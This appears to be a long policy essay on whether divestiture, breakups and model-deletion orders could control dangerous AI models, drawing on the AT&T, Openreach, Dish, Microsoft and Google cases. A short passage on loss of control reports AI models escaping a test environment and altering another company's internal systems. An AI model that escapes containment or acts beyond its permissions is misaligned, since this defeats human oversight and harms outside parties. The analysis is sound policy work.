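# Forced divestiture and structural remedies as tools for controlling dangerous AI systems

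## Structural remedies and the parts of an AI system

A government that considers an AI model too dangerous to stay with the company that built it might ask a court or regulator to transfer the model to another holder, split the company, or have the model destroyed. Lawyers call such orders structural remedies. Governments have used comparable measures against oil, tobacco and telephone companies for more than a century, mostly under competition law (called antitrust law in the United States). Whether a structural remedy would achieve anything against an AI model depends partly on who has the legal power to order it, and also on what the model consists of, where its parts are stored and how easily someone can copy them.

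### Structural and conduct remedies

A structural remedy changes who owns or controls a business or an asset, while a conduct remedy leaves ownership alone and tells the company what it must or must not do. If the only two bakeries in a town merge, a court could impose a structural remedy by making the new owner sell one, or a conduct remedy by letting the owner keep both but forbidding a rise in the price of bread. The OECD's *Remedies and commitments in abuse cases* (2022), a background note for competition authorities, describes structural remedies as orders to "divest, release or carve-out" assets. The description covers intangible assets, which make up most of an AI model.

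A structural remedy acts once, by taking away the company's ability and incentive to misbehave. It is hard to evade and doesn't require the years of monitoring that a conduct remedy does. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Merger Remedies Manual* (2020), which the department withdrew in April 2022, warned that conduct remedies are hard to write, hard to enforce and likely to fit worse as the market changes. Structural remedies appeal to people worried about dangerous AI models because a rule requiring careful behaviour protects the public only while the developer obeys it.

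Structural remedies have drawbacks. The separated business may fail, or no suitable buyer may exist, and the order interferes with property rights that often have constitutional protection. European Union law therefore allows them in abuse cases only where no conduct remedy would work equally well, or where an equally effective conduct remedy would burden the company more. South African law is similar. Hammer's *Behavioral Antitrust Realism* describes United States enforcement as alternating for over a century between dissolving firms and supervising them, with courts now leaning towards supervision.

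Structural remedies include divestiture, by sale or spin-off, and structural separation. In a sale, the company transfers a unit or an asset to a buyer. In a spin-off, the unit becomes an independent company and the parent's shareholders usually receive its shares, so the order does not depend on finding a buyer. Structural separation bans a company from owning two lines of business at once. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* gives AI examples, including keeping cloud companies out of the market for AI models and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) would keep breakups as a last resort and divide companies by function, as the AT&T breakup did. One version would bar companies that do certain kinds of AI research from using that research commercially.

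Dissolution goes further because the whole company ceases to exist and successor companies take over its parts. Destruction can take the form of a model deletion order. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes how such an order makes a company delete wrongfully obtained data and the models it built with that data. The order is a borderline case under the definition because nobody receives the asset, but it ends the owner's control more completely than a sale would. It was originally a response to misuse of data, but a model built with lawful data can also be dangerous.

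Who can issue these orders depends on the country and the subject. The US Justice Department must either persuade a court to break up a company or negotiate a consent decree, a settlement that binds the company once a federal judge enters it. The European Commission can impose a structural remedy itself, and in South Africa a specialist tribunal orders divestitures. Heads of state and legislatures get involved mainly when national security is at stake. A US president can order a foreign owner to sell an American business, and Congress can require a sale by statute, as it did for TikTok.

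Competition law also limits the purposes a remedy may serve. A later OECD paper states that a remedy should serve only to correct the harm to competition that the authority has identified. A model that helps an amateur attack a power grid may not harm competition. A regulator whose real concern is danger therefore needs either a competition violation to justify the order or a different law.

### What a frontier AI system consists of

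A court that orders a sale must specify what the buyer gets. The Justice Department's manual called for a divestiture to include every asset the buyer needs to compete over the long term, and for the decree to name each one. A bakery's list is short and covers its premises, ovens, recipes and lease. The list for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is longer and less familiar.

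*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2025) divides an AI system into seven parts to examine which ones a developer should open to the public. The same division also helps show which parts an order could reach. During training, code running on specialised chips processes a large body of data to produce the weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. When a customer uses the model, different code loads the weights onto chips, filters check inputs and outputs, and the system keeps logs. The table below regroups the parts and adds the copies on cloud partners' servers.

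| Part | Can someone duplicate it? | Can the owner sell it? | Can an order destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, exactly and cheaply | Yes | Only if it reaches every copy |
| Training and serving code | Yes | Yes | Only if it reaches every copy, and staff could rewrite much of it |
| Data | Yes | In part; licences and privacy law restrict transfer | The company's own copies, yes; public sources remain |
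| Computing power under contract | No | The contract can pass to a new customer if its terms or the provider allow | An order can end the contract; the chips survive |
| Safety filters and monitoring | The software, yes; the team that runs it, no | Yes, usually along with the model | Yes, easily, which leaves the model less safe |
| Staff knowledge | It spreads as people talk, publish and change jobs | No; a buyer can only offer people jobs | No |
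| Copies with cloud partners | They are duplicates already | The developer can sell its rights, but the partner has to hand over or erase the file | Only if the order binds the partner |

Most orders would target a model's weights, which can fit on a portable drive. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. The weights may also have a different legal status from the code. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that US free speech law probably protects a model's algorithms but probably not its weights.

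A model's weights can't be run without serving code and suitable chips. Software for chips from Nvidia, the market leader, generally depends on CUDA, the company's proprietary programming interface. Nobel and colleagues point out that this makes switching to other hardware difficult. A new owner with different machines could spend months getting even a complete model to run well.

Data is easier to divide than weights. A court could give one successor company the music-listening records and another the location records, but it cannot split the weights the same way, because training blends everything together. Solanki and Creager (2024), in *Promoting User Data Autonomy During the Dissolution of a Monopolistic Firm*, tested a way around this on small models. In one test they took an image generator with ten classes of picture, gave an imaginary successor company the data for three, and trained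 the parent's model further on only those three. Before this extra training, 38% of the pictures they requested from the other seven classes failed to match the class. Afterwards 84% failed, while accuracy on the three kept classes barely changed, from 54.4% to 53.6%. A fresh model trained only on the successor's data failed on 92% of the withheld classes, but its accuracy on the kept classes was just 27%. The method looks practical for a breakup over competition, but it is awkward for a dangerous model because every successor begins with a full copy of the parent's weights. Results on small pictures are also weak evidence about whether a frontier model would lose the ability to write an exploit.

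Computing power is the only part that resembles ordinary industrial equipment, and developers rent much of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investor newsletter capefearadvisors, describes one of these commitments, a contract with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month that runs to May 2029 and that either side can cancel. An order to sell the business would have to address each of these contracts, and a buyer who received the model's weights without them might have nowhere to run it.

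The filters, the monitoring and the system prompt, which is a standing instruction the developer adds to each user's request, are mostly outside the weights. Small changes to these parts can greatly alter behaviour. Nobel and colleagues recall that xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was calling itself MechaHitler. Developers also train some caution into the weights, but a later holder can train it out. Transferring the weights without the filters, the logs and the monitoring team therefore delivers a system that differs from the one the regulator examined and is probably more dangerous.

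A court cannot force researchers to move with the assets it orders sold. Some employers slow departures with non-compete clauses, and Nobel and colleagues cite a report that Google DeepMind put some senior staff on a year of paid leave before they could join a rival. California, where much of the American industry is based, does not enforce such clauses. Departing staff therefore take know-how out of any structure an order creates, and after a model is deleted, the people who could rebuild it still know how.

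Cloud partners complicate structural remedies because they are separate companies. Large cloud providers run other developers' models in their own data centres and sell their customers access to them. According to the Justice Department's manual, a decree may fail if it does not bind everyone whose cooperation the remedy needs. That general point applies here because an order that names only the developer could leave a working copy running on a cloud provider's machines.

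### Why a file differs from a factory

A company that sells a factory or a telephone exchange no longer has it, and anyone can check this by looking at who runs the building. Much of the case for structural remedies, that they act once and need little supervision, rests on this fact.

A developer that sells a model's weights sends a copy and keeps the original unless somebody makes sure it is deleted. An order to transfer a model must therefore require the seller both to deliver the weights and to erase its own copies, and only delivery is easy to verify. Competition lawyers know a milder form of this problem from patents, brands and software. The Justice Department warned in its manual that letting a merged firm keep access to intangible assets it had divested could put competition at risk. The buyer of a patent can sue a seller who keeps using the invention, and the threat of damages is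 the main deterrent. But a lawsuit is a poor safeguard against a thief abroad, or against someone finding a forgotten backup years later.

Unlike a telephone exchange, a model can also be copied in part by using it. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another and captures much of its ability without access to its weights.

Destroying a model also differs from destroying a factory. If a government demolishes a factory, the owner must pay the full cost of replacing it. A developer who deletes a model but keeps the code, data, computing contracts and staff can train a similar one, probably for less, because methods improve and chips get cheaper. Physical control still matters for chips, because a frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware to serve many users. A stolen or forgotten copy is therefore of limited use to someone without that hardware.

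An order against a model therefore loses the main advantage of a structural remedy. Somebody has to keep checking for a file on a disk, much as they would have to keep monitoring compliance with a conduct remedy.

### Three aims and four kinds of danger

An order against a dangerous model could have one of three aims. Separation splits the developer, so that the people who train models, the business that sells them and perhaps the data centres have different owners. Transfer moves the model to a new holder, such as another company, a public body or a trust, and ensures that the developer no longer has it. Retirement ensures that nobody runs the model, either by locking the weights away or by deleting them. An order that only restricts access does none of these. The US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models was an example. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend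 access* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals and that the company complied by switching both models off for everyone. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported the end of the restrictions on 30 June.

The appropriate aim depends on the danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Four kinds of danger recur in the debate.

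Misuse is when a person uses the model to do harm, for example to break into computer systems. Retiring the model stops this if no copy survives, and a transfer helps if the new holder vets its users more strictly. Splitting the developer does little to prevent misuse, and may make it worse if several successors each sell the same model.

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply. The risk of theft depends on how many places hold a copy and how secure each place is. Separation usually increases the number of places. Transferring the weights to a more secure holder could reduce the risk, although they are exposed during the move.

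Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people running it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes two cases from 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, according to security researchers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. A new owner would not have changed either model's tendencies, so a transfer helps only if the new owner contains the model better. Retiring the model is the more direct remedy, but it may already be too late to retire an open-weight model, since anyone can download its weights.

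Concentrated power is a different kind of danger because it depends on who holds the model, and it would remain even if the model worked perfectly. Separation is the natural aim in this case and the closest to what competition law already does. Transfer can make this danger worse. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, warns against any president having sole control over frontier AI. An order that moved a model from a company to the executive branch would bring that outcome closer, even if it made the weights much harder to steal.

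## The breakup of AT&T and later telecom separations

In January 1984, AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, gave up its local telephone business under a settlement with the Justice Department. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, describe this as the only US breakup of a monopolist in a century under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies. An earlier settlement, in 1956, tried to restrain AT&T mostly with rules about its conduct, so economists can compare the two approaches within the same firm.

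AT&T and its subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System, did almost everything in the telephone business. The Bell Operating Companies ran more than 85% of local service. AT&T Long Lines had about 85% of the long-distance market, Western Electric made 82% of the country's telephone equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. In 1974 the group employed a million people, and its revenue was a larger share of the American economy than Apple's was in 2020.

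AT&T's control of local telephone networks gave it power over the long-distance and equipment markets. Rival long-distance carriers needed its local Bell companies to carry each call the last few miles, and rival manufacturers needed permission to connect their telephones to the network, but the Bell companies could refuse both.

### The 1956 decree and its patent licences

The government first sued in January 1949, seeking to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing manufacturers. AT&T fought back through the Defense Department, which relied on Bell for military research. Judge Harold Greene, who later presided over the breakup, described this effort in his August 1982 opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*. The Secretary of Defense sent the Attorney General a letter, drafted by AT&T, saying that separating Western Electric from AT&T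 would damage critical defence projects.

The settlement of January 1956 let AT&T keep Western Electric. AT&T agreed to stay out of every business except regulated communications and to license its patents to anyone. The trade magazine Broadcasting reported that AT&T, which was worth $14 billion, also agreed to sell Westrex, a maker of sound equipment for films with sales of $16 million a year.

The licences mattered more than intended. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, count 7,820 patents that became free to use, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. To measure the effect, they compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents of other firms from the same years and technical classes, with equal numbers of earlier citations. Inventors must cite the older patents they build on, so citations show roughly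 who is using an invention. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. Over the next five years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than the comparison suggests they would have without the licences. The rise was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% among large, old companies.

The journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), confirms that all of this extra activity took place outside telecommunications. In telephone equipment, the market the government had sued over, free patents changed little. The local Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a competitor could copy the technology but had nobody to sell it to. The licences did help to spread the transistor, and Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with letting the American chip industry get started.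 The same rapid spread would have been harmful if the technology had been dangerous.

### The 1974 suit and the settlement

The Justice Department sued again in November 1974, alleging that Bell had kept rival long-distance carriers off its local networks, refused to connect other manufacturers' equipment, and steered most of its own purchases to Western Electric. In *The AT&T Case*, Kauper (2009), who directed the filing, recalls battles within the agency and leaks to reporters.

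The case moved slowly. Disputes halted the exchange of evidence for more than thirty months. In 1978 the court ordered the two sides to narrow their arguments in a series of written statements, which still left 82 episodes to try. The trial opened in January 1981, and the government called close to a hundred witnesses and AT&T about 250. William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and the Reagan administration to settle. He thought that regulation itself gave AT&T a reason to shut out rivals, because with its local rates capped, it could earn more by excluding them from less strictly regulated businesses.

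In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case, and by the end of the year AT&T's directors had authorised negotiations. The two sides announced a settlement on 8 January 1982, less than two weeks before AT&T was due to finish presenting its evidence. AT&T would give up the local companies and keep long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs. In return the government would lift the 1956 restrictions, freeing AT&T to enter other industries. The company admitted no wrongdoing.

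The parties tried to file the deal in New Jersey as an amendment to the 1956 decree, which would have avoided the Tunney Act's requirement that a judge decide whether an antitrust settlement serves the public interest. Judge Greene called their reasoning "disingenuous" and held the review anyway. More than 600 people and organisations commented, and he made the parties change several terms before he approved the deal on 24 August. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued the revised deal as the *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982).

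### How AT&T divided its assets

The decree gave AT&T six months to submit a reorganisation plan and eighteen months to complete the split. It divided the country into "exchange areas", each covering one or more neighbouring communities and usually no more than one large metropolitan area. The local companies would carry calls within an area, and long-distance carriers, including AT&T, would carry calls between areas.

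The breakup divided assets by function. Equipment that served local calls went to the local companies, and the rest stayed with AT&T. This rule decided who got at least 80% of the assets, but the remainder served both functions, such as a building that housed local and long-distance switches. AT&T wanted to allocate these by "reasonable, neutrally applied criteria". Greene thought this would let AT&T keep its most useful assets and leave the local companies with outdated equipment and the worst property. He insisted on a stricter rule that gave each shared asset to the side that used it more and let the other side lease part of it.

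| Part of the Bell System | Who received it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Local lines and exchanges | Local companies | They had to serve all long-distance carriers equally |
| Long-distance network | AT&T | None on ownership |
| Shared buildings, cables and switches | Whichever side used them more | The other side could lease, but not co-own |
| Telephones and other equipment on customers' premises | AT&T | Local companies could sell new equipment but not make it |
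| Western Electric and Bell Labs | AT&T | Both had to support the local companies until September 1987 |
| Patents and other technical information | AT&T, with rights for the local companies | The rights had to be sufficient for independent operation |
| Yellow Pages | Local companies | Greene added this to the settlement |

AT&T grouped its 22 local companies into seven regional ones and distributed the shares in them to its shareholders. Because the same people would still own the same assets, Greene saw no need for either side to pay the other. He also accepted valuing the assets at book value, the figure already in the companies' regulated accounts, since a market valuation would have taken years of hearings. To keep AT&T from loading the new companies with debt, the decree set debt at about 45% of their capital, or 50% for the Pacific company.

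Kwoka and Valletti's *Scrambled Eggs and Paralyzed Policy* draws on an insider's account of the breakup. In two years, AT&T reassigned 70 million customer accounts, 24,000 buildings, 177,000 vehicles and a million employees. The decree required AT&T to transfer enough staff for the local companies to operate independently. The union could keep bargaining nationally with all the successors.

Bell Labs was harder to divide because the local companies depended on its research, which could not be split by region. The decree left Bell Labs with AT&T but required AT&T to give the local companies priority support for five years. It also let the local companies set up a joint engineering organisation, which became Bellcore. The decree gave them rights to use technical information, which it defined to include patents, copyrights, trade secrets and training. This suited a remedy meant to create capable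 independent companies, but because AT&T could go on using the same information, it would not suit a remedy meant to take a capability away from its owner.

### Equal access, business bans and a supervising judge

Spinning off the local companies removed their reason to favour AT&T, but it did not change their exchanges, which Western Electric and Bell had built for one carrier. A customer still dialled ten or eleven digits to make a long-distance call through AT&T and 22 or 23 to use a competitor.

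The decree therefore required each local company to provide equal access, which meant offering every long-distance carrier connections as good as AT&T's, starting in September 1984. Each company had to provide equal access on a third of its lines by September 1985 and, by September 1986, at every exchange that received a genuine request. Customers could choose a default carrier and then dial as they always had. A local company could leave out an old or small exchange only if it proved to the court that the cost clearly outweighed the benefit. Greene also required a notice on telephone bills explaining that AT&T no longer had any connection with the local company.

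The local companies still had monopolies that they could have used against new rivals, just as AT&T had. The decree therefore banned them from long distance, information services, equipment manufacturing, and nearly every other business that was not a regulated monopoly. A company could escape a ban by showing "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the market it wanted to enter. The decree also barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years.

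These rules made the breakup a mixture of structural and conduct remedies, which is also how Hammer classifies it. Greene oversaw the rules for over a decade. He had to approve AT&T's plan of reorganisation, and afterwards any party or local company could ask him to interpret, enforce or change the decree. The Justice Department promised to report every three years on whether the bans were still necessary, as Judge Stephen Williams noted in a later appeal. After the first report, companies filed motions that together sought to end all the bans. Greene ruled on the motions in 1987 and kept the bans on long distance and manufacturing. He lifted the ban on information services in 1991, after an appeals court told him to reconsider it.

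The Department of Justice's *Motion of the United States for a Modification of the Decree* shows how detailed the supervision became. It proposed a trial in which Ameritech, a regional company, would offer long-distance service in a limited area once local competition had developed, with both the department and the court supervising.

Congress ended this arrangement with the Telecommunications Act of February 1996, which gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal telephone regulator, authority to decide when a regional company could offer long distance. In *United States of America v. Western Electric Company* (1996), the court terminated the decree as of 8 February.

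### What the breakup changed

The clearest effect was on the equipment market, where 26 years of free patents had achieved little. The local companies now had independent owners and bought more from other suppliers. Watzinger and Schnitzer cite research showing that Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of American firms making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

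AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from around 90% in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s. Prices fell too, but how much of that the breakup caused is disputed. Long-distance carriers pay local companies an access charge for starting and finishing each call. In the 1980s the FCC cut these charges and recovered much of the money through fixed monthly fees on local bills, which offset part of what customers saved on calls. In slides presented at a Department of Justice hearing, a critic attributed most of the fall in prices to these cuts and noted that rates fell faster in Canada and the European Union, which had not broken up their telephone companies. That comparison makes it hard to credit the breakup with the whole fall, but it is weaker evidence that the breakup contributed nothing, since those countries started from different prices and opened their markets at different times.

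Many people in 1984 worried most about what the breakup would do to Bell Labs. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) lists the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system among the lab's inventions. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested whether the breakup damaged innovation by comparing patents in technical groups where Bell had been active with patents in similar groups where it had not. Patenting in the two sets followed the same trend from 1970 until the settlement, then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Firms with no previous patents produced 37% of the increase, and most of the rest came from firms that already worked in related technology.

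Bell's own patenting record after the breakup was mixed. Its successors filed 107 fewer patents a year, or 24% fewer, than a "synthetic Bell" built from the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's history before 1982. But they filed about 16 more patents in the top tenth for later citations than a second weighted group of firms.

The industry-wide result is fairly convincing. Research spending in telecommunications also rose after the breakup, so companies were not just filing more patents, and the same paper reports a similar 15% rise in oil patents after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. The estimate for Bell itself is less reliable. IBM makes up half of the synthetic Bell, and the government dropped its own breakup suit against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. IBM's later patenting may therefore reflect the end of that suit. Patents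 are also a poor measure of long-term science, which often produces none for decades.

### Costs and later mergers

The breakup took just over nine years from complaint to completion, and supervision lasted another twelve. The breakup also threatened the subsidies that had kept local telephone service cheap. The original settlement would have stopped the local companies from publishing the Yellow Pages, whose advertising income helped to hold down local rates. California estimated that replacing that income would add two dollars a month to the cost of a telephone line. This was one reason Judge Greene changed the term. The Defense Department objected to losing a single national network, so the decree required a central point of contact for emergencies.

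Assessments of the breakup differ sharply. Crandall (2003), in *Costly Exercises in Futility*, treats it as one of many breakups that were not worth their cost. He argues that long-distance competition did not require separating the local companies from AT&T, and that wireless telephones eventually did more to promote it. *AT&T: Practical Lessons From the Impossible Breakup* (2026) concludes instead that AT&T carried out the split quickly and with minimal adverse effects. These assessments partly address different questions, since the critics ask whether less drastic measures would have produced the same competition, while the defenders mainly show that the split was feasible. The evidence on equipment favours the breakup, because less drastic measures had been in force there since 1956.

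Most of the pieces later rejoined. SBC, one of the seven regional companies, bought two of the others, and in 2005 it bought AT&T itself and took its name. It next bought a fourth regional company, BellSouth, for $67 billion. In *The AT&T/BellSouth Merger*, Winston and Crandall (2006) saw no threat to competition from that purchase. Two more of the seven became part of Verizon. Kwoka and Valletti blame later regulators, who chose not to make the local companies open their networks to rivals.

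The mergers did not recreate the old monopoly, because cable and wireless companies now competed for the same customers. The equipment business, which AT&T had spun off in 1996 as Lucent along with most of Bell Labs, also stayed separate. Still, the ownership boundaries of 1984 lasted only about two decades. The decree had barred AT&T from buying back any of the local companies, but that ban expired with the decree.

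### Openreach

Britain tried to get the benefits of a breakup without changing who owned the network. BT, the former state telephone company, owned the lines into most homes and competed with the broadband companies that had to rent them. The regulator, Ofcom, began by requiring BT to keep separate accounts for its different businesses (accounting separation) and to let rivals connect to its network. Kwoka and Valletti report that competition failed to develop and that rivals accused BT of favouring its own retail business.

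In 2005 Ofcom considered a full breakup of BT. BT avoided it by offering 236 legally binding undertakings. It put its local lines into a new division, Openreach, with its own board, brand and management, and promised that the division would treat all broadband companies alike. This is called functional separation. Rivals then installed their own equipment in BT's exchanges, and BT responded by improving its service.

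Complaints continued because BT still controlled Openreach's budget and kept its profits. In 2017 BT agreed to turn Openreach into a legally separate company with a more independent board, and the staff moved to it the following year. BT continued to own all the shares and the physical network.

Openreach falls between the two kinds of remedy. The reorganisation changed who made daily decisions, but BT kept the same financial interest in favouring its own retail arm, so Ofcom had to keep monitoring it. But Britain avoided dividing pensions, debts and property between two owners. BT seems to have offered the reorganisation largely because of the threat of a full breakup, since it made the offer only when Ofcom was considering one.

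### Dish and the fourth carrier

In 2019 the Justice Department used a divestiture to create a new mobile competitor. T-Mobile wanted to buy Sprint, which would reduce the number of national mobile networks from four to three. The department allowed the merger on condition that the companies sell assets to Dish, a satellite television company that owned a lot of unused radio spectrum but had no mobile network. A court approved the settlement in 2020.

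Dish bought Boost, a prepaid brand with about nine million customers, and the right to buy some of Sprint's spectrum. T-Mobile had to offer Dish at least 20,000 disused cell sites and carry Dish customers' calls for seven years while Dish built its own network. Dish also promised the FCC that its network would cover 70% of the population by June 2023.

The buyer, Dish, thus depended on its largest competitor, T-Mobile, from the first day. The two companies soon quarrelled over T-Mobile's decision to shut down an old Sprint network that many Boost customers still used. Dish met its coverage target, but it was deeply in debt and Boost lost customers.

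In 2025 the FCC questioned whether EchoStar, by then Dish's parent, was using its spectrum properly. In response, EchoStar agreed to sell much of it, to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion. It began to take down its own network and moved Boost's traffic to other carriers, mainly AT&T. By the start of 2026, Boost was a brand selling service over its competitors' towers, and the United States again had three national mobile networks.

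The Bell companies started with customers, trained staff, working equipment and a steady income. The Justice Department's remedy gave Dish a customer list, some spectrum and access to a competitor's network, but Dish had to build the rest of a working business with borrowed money.

### Why the telephone network could be divided

The Bell System was already divided in ways that made it easier to split. Each telephone line ran to one house, each exchange served one district, and the 22 local companies were separate corporations with their own territories, accounts and state regulators. Kwoka and Valletti call such divisions "fault lines" and treat them as the natural place to split a company. Where no such division existed, as with shared buildings and Bell Labs, the decree needed special tests, leases or years of compulsory support.

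The telephone companies also had experienced regulators before the breakup. The FCC and the state commissions set their prices and had decades of their accounts, which is why Greene could use book values. The regulators remained after 1984 to supervise the local monopolies the breakup left in place. Kramer (2022), in *A Lesson From the Landmark AT&T Breakup*, argues that success required both antitrust enforcers and a specialist regulator.

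Finally, the government did not need to act quickly. A copper line laid in 1974 still did the same job in 1984, and the harm from high prices, though real, built up gradually. A frontier AI model can be obsolete within a year, and a stolen or misused one can cause harm within days. A court could divide some of an AI developer's assets, such as data centres and customer contracts, much as Greene divided the telephone exchanges. But the developer's model weights are closer to Bell's technical information, which AT&T kept under the decree.

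## Breakup cases against software and internet companies

Since the AT&T settlement, courts have ruled on four US government requests to break up a software or internet company: one against Microsoft, two against Google and one against Meta. A judge granted only the Microsoft request, in June 2000, and an appeals court overturned that order a year later. The other three requests failed between September 2025 and September 2026, and appeals followed in all three.

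### How a court chooses a remedy

American law does not forbid monopolies as such, so the government has to prove both that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out competitors, not just by offering something better. If the government succeeds, the judge usually holds a second hearing months later to decide on a remedy.

Judge Amit Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) in the Google search case reviews the rules for antitrust remedies. A remedy should reopen the market, take away what the company gained by breaking the law and stop it from doing so again. It may not punish the company or give special help to one competitor. The Supreme Court has given differing guidance on how far judges should go. In 1961 it called divestiture the "most drastic, but most effective" remedy, and said that a company can't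 avoid it by pleading hardship if nothing else will work. In 2021 it urged caution because judges are not experts on the industries before them and are poor at day-to-day supervision. Mehta took this as a reason for general restraint, but the point about supervision applies mainly to conduct remedies.

Courts have been most willing to order divestiture when a company built its monopoly by buying other businesses, partly because the acquired business is an obvious piece to sell. Most of the disputed software products, however, were developed inside one company and share engineers and computers with its other products. A court that starts with a conduct remedy can still order stronger measures later. In 1968 the Supreme Court told a judge to consider such measures against United Shoe Machinery because competition had not returned ten years after the original judgment.

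### Microsoft and the causal connection requirement

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Microsoft's Windows operating system ran on most personal computers. The company saw the Netscape Navigator browser and the Java programming technology as threats because they might one day have let programs run on any operating system, which would have made Windows easier to replace. Microsoft closed off the main channels through which both reached users. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found this illegal, and in June 2000 he ordered Microsoft to split into an operating system company and an applications company. He did so without hearing evidence on whether a split was a good remedy.

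In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly but threw out the order to break up the company. The court ruled that Jackson should have held a hearing on the remedy and had not properly explained his choice. It also removed him from the case for discussing it with reporters.

The same ruling established that a breakup requires stronger proof of causation than a finding of liability does. To find a company liable, a court need only infer that its conduct "reasonably appears capable" of having contributed significantly to its monopoly. To break the company up, the court needs "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the company's market power. Suppose a town's largest bakery threatens to stop supplying any café that buys from a newcomer. The threats are illegal if they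 plausibly helped keep the newcomer out. But if most customers would have stayed anyway because the bread is better, a breakup would take away a position the bakery largely earned.

The appeals court did not say how clear the indication must be. In the search case, Google argued that the government had to prove Google would have lost its monopoly without the illegal conduct, a standard lawyers call but-for causation. Mehta disagreed. He pointed out that Jackson never made such a finding about Microsoft, yet the appeals court sent the case back for a new judge to reconsider a breakup, which would have been pointless if the law required that finding. Nobody can reliably reconstruct how a market would have developed, and Google's own economic expert accepted that he could not do so precisely. The standard therefore falls somewhere between showing that the conduct plausibly contributed to the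 monopoly and proving what would have happened without it, which leaves a lot to the individual judge.

No court applied the test to a Microsoft breakup, because the Justice Department dropped its request in September 2001 and settled two months later. Several states rejected the settlement and sought tougher terms. In November 2002 a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, imposed a conduct decree that barred Microsoft from retaliating against computer makers who promoted competing software. Microsoft also had to disclose the technical information other companies needed to make their products work with Windows. She refused to make Microsoft distribute Java, calling the proposal "market engineering" because it would have favoured one competitor. The appeals court upheld the decree in 2004, and parts of it ran until May 2011. Windows still dominated personal computers then, but smartphones had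 made that dominance less important.

### Google search and the Chrome browser

In October 2020 the Justice Department and eleven states sued Google over contracts that made its search engine the default on nearly all phones and computers. Google had these contracts with Apple, Mozilla, Android phone makers and wireless carriers, and in 2021 it paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion. The contracts left competitors with fewer searches, and so with less of the data they needed to improve. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the contracts were illegal.

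The government then asked the court to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, along with Chromium, the open-source software it is built on, and to bar Google from releasing another browser without the court's permission. If competition had not increased substantially after five years, Google would also have to sell the Android operating system, unless it could show that owning Android was not a significant reason for the lack of improvement. The government also wanted to ban nearly all payments for search placement and to make Google share data with competitors. It had dropped an earlier demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Google offered to give up exclusive contracts for three years and said the court could do little more.

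Judge Amit Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome on 2 September 2025. Chrome accounts for about 20% of American searches, and he accepted that its default setting helped Google. But the illegal contracts were with other companies, and nobody had shown that Google's ownership of Chrome was unlawful. More than 80% of Chrome's monthly users live outside the United States, while the case concerned only the American market. The government also had not shown that conduct remedies would fail without the sale.

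He also held that the government had not met the causal connection requirement. Google's contracts had contributed significantly to its monopoly, but so had the quality of its search engine, its investments and its brand. After two trials, he could not find that its dominance was "sufficiently attributable" to illegal conduct. This is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody can reconstruct the market as it would have been without that conduct, and with the treatise he quoted, which says courts should resolve plausible doubts against the monopolist. Nearly any dominant company with a good product can point to lawful reasons for its success, so applying the requirement this way would protect most of them from a breakup. A leading AI developer could make the same argument about the quality of its models.

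Mehta expected a sale of Chrome to be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome has no finance or human resources department of its own. It uses Google's systems for sign-in, storage and security, and private software connections for translation, updates and warnings about dangerous websites. A buyer would have needed to rebuild these or keep getting them from Google. Much of this evidence came from Parisa Tabriz, who ran Chrome for Google, and Jason Nieh, an expert witness for Google. Both knew the subject well, but neither was a neutral source on how hard a sale would be.

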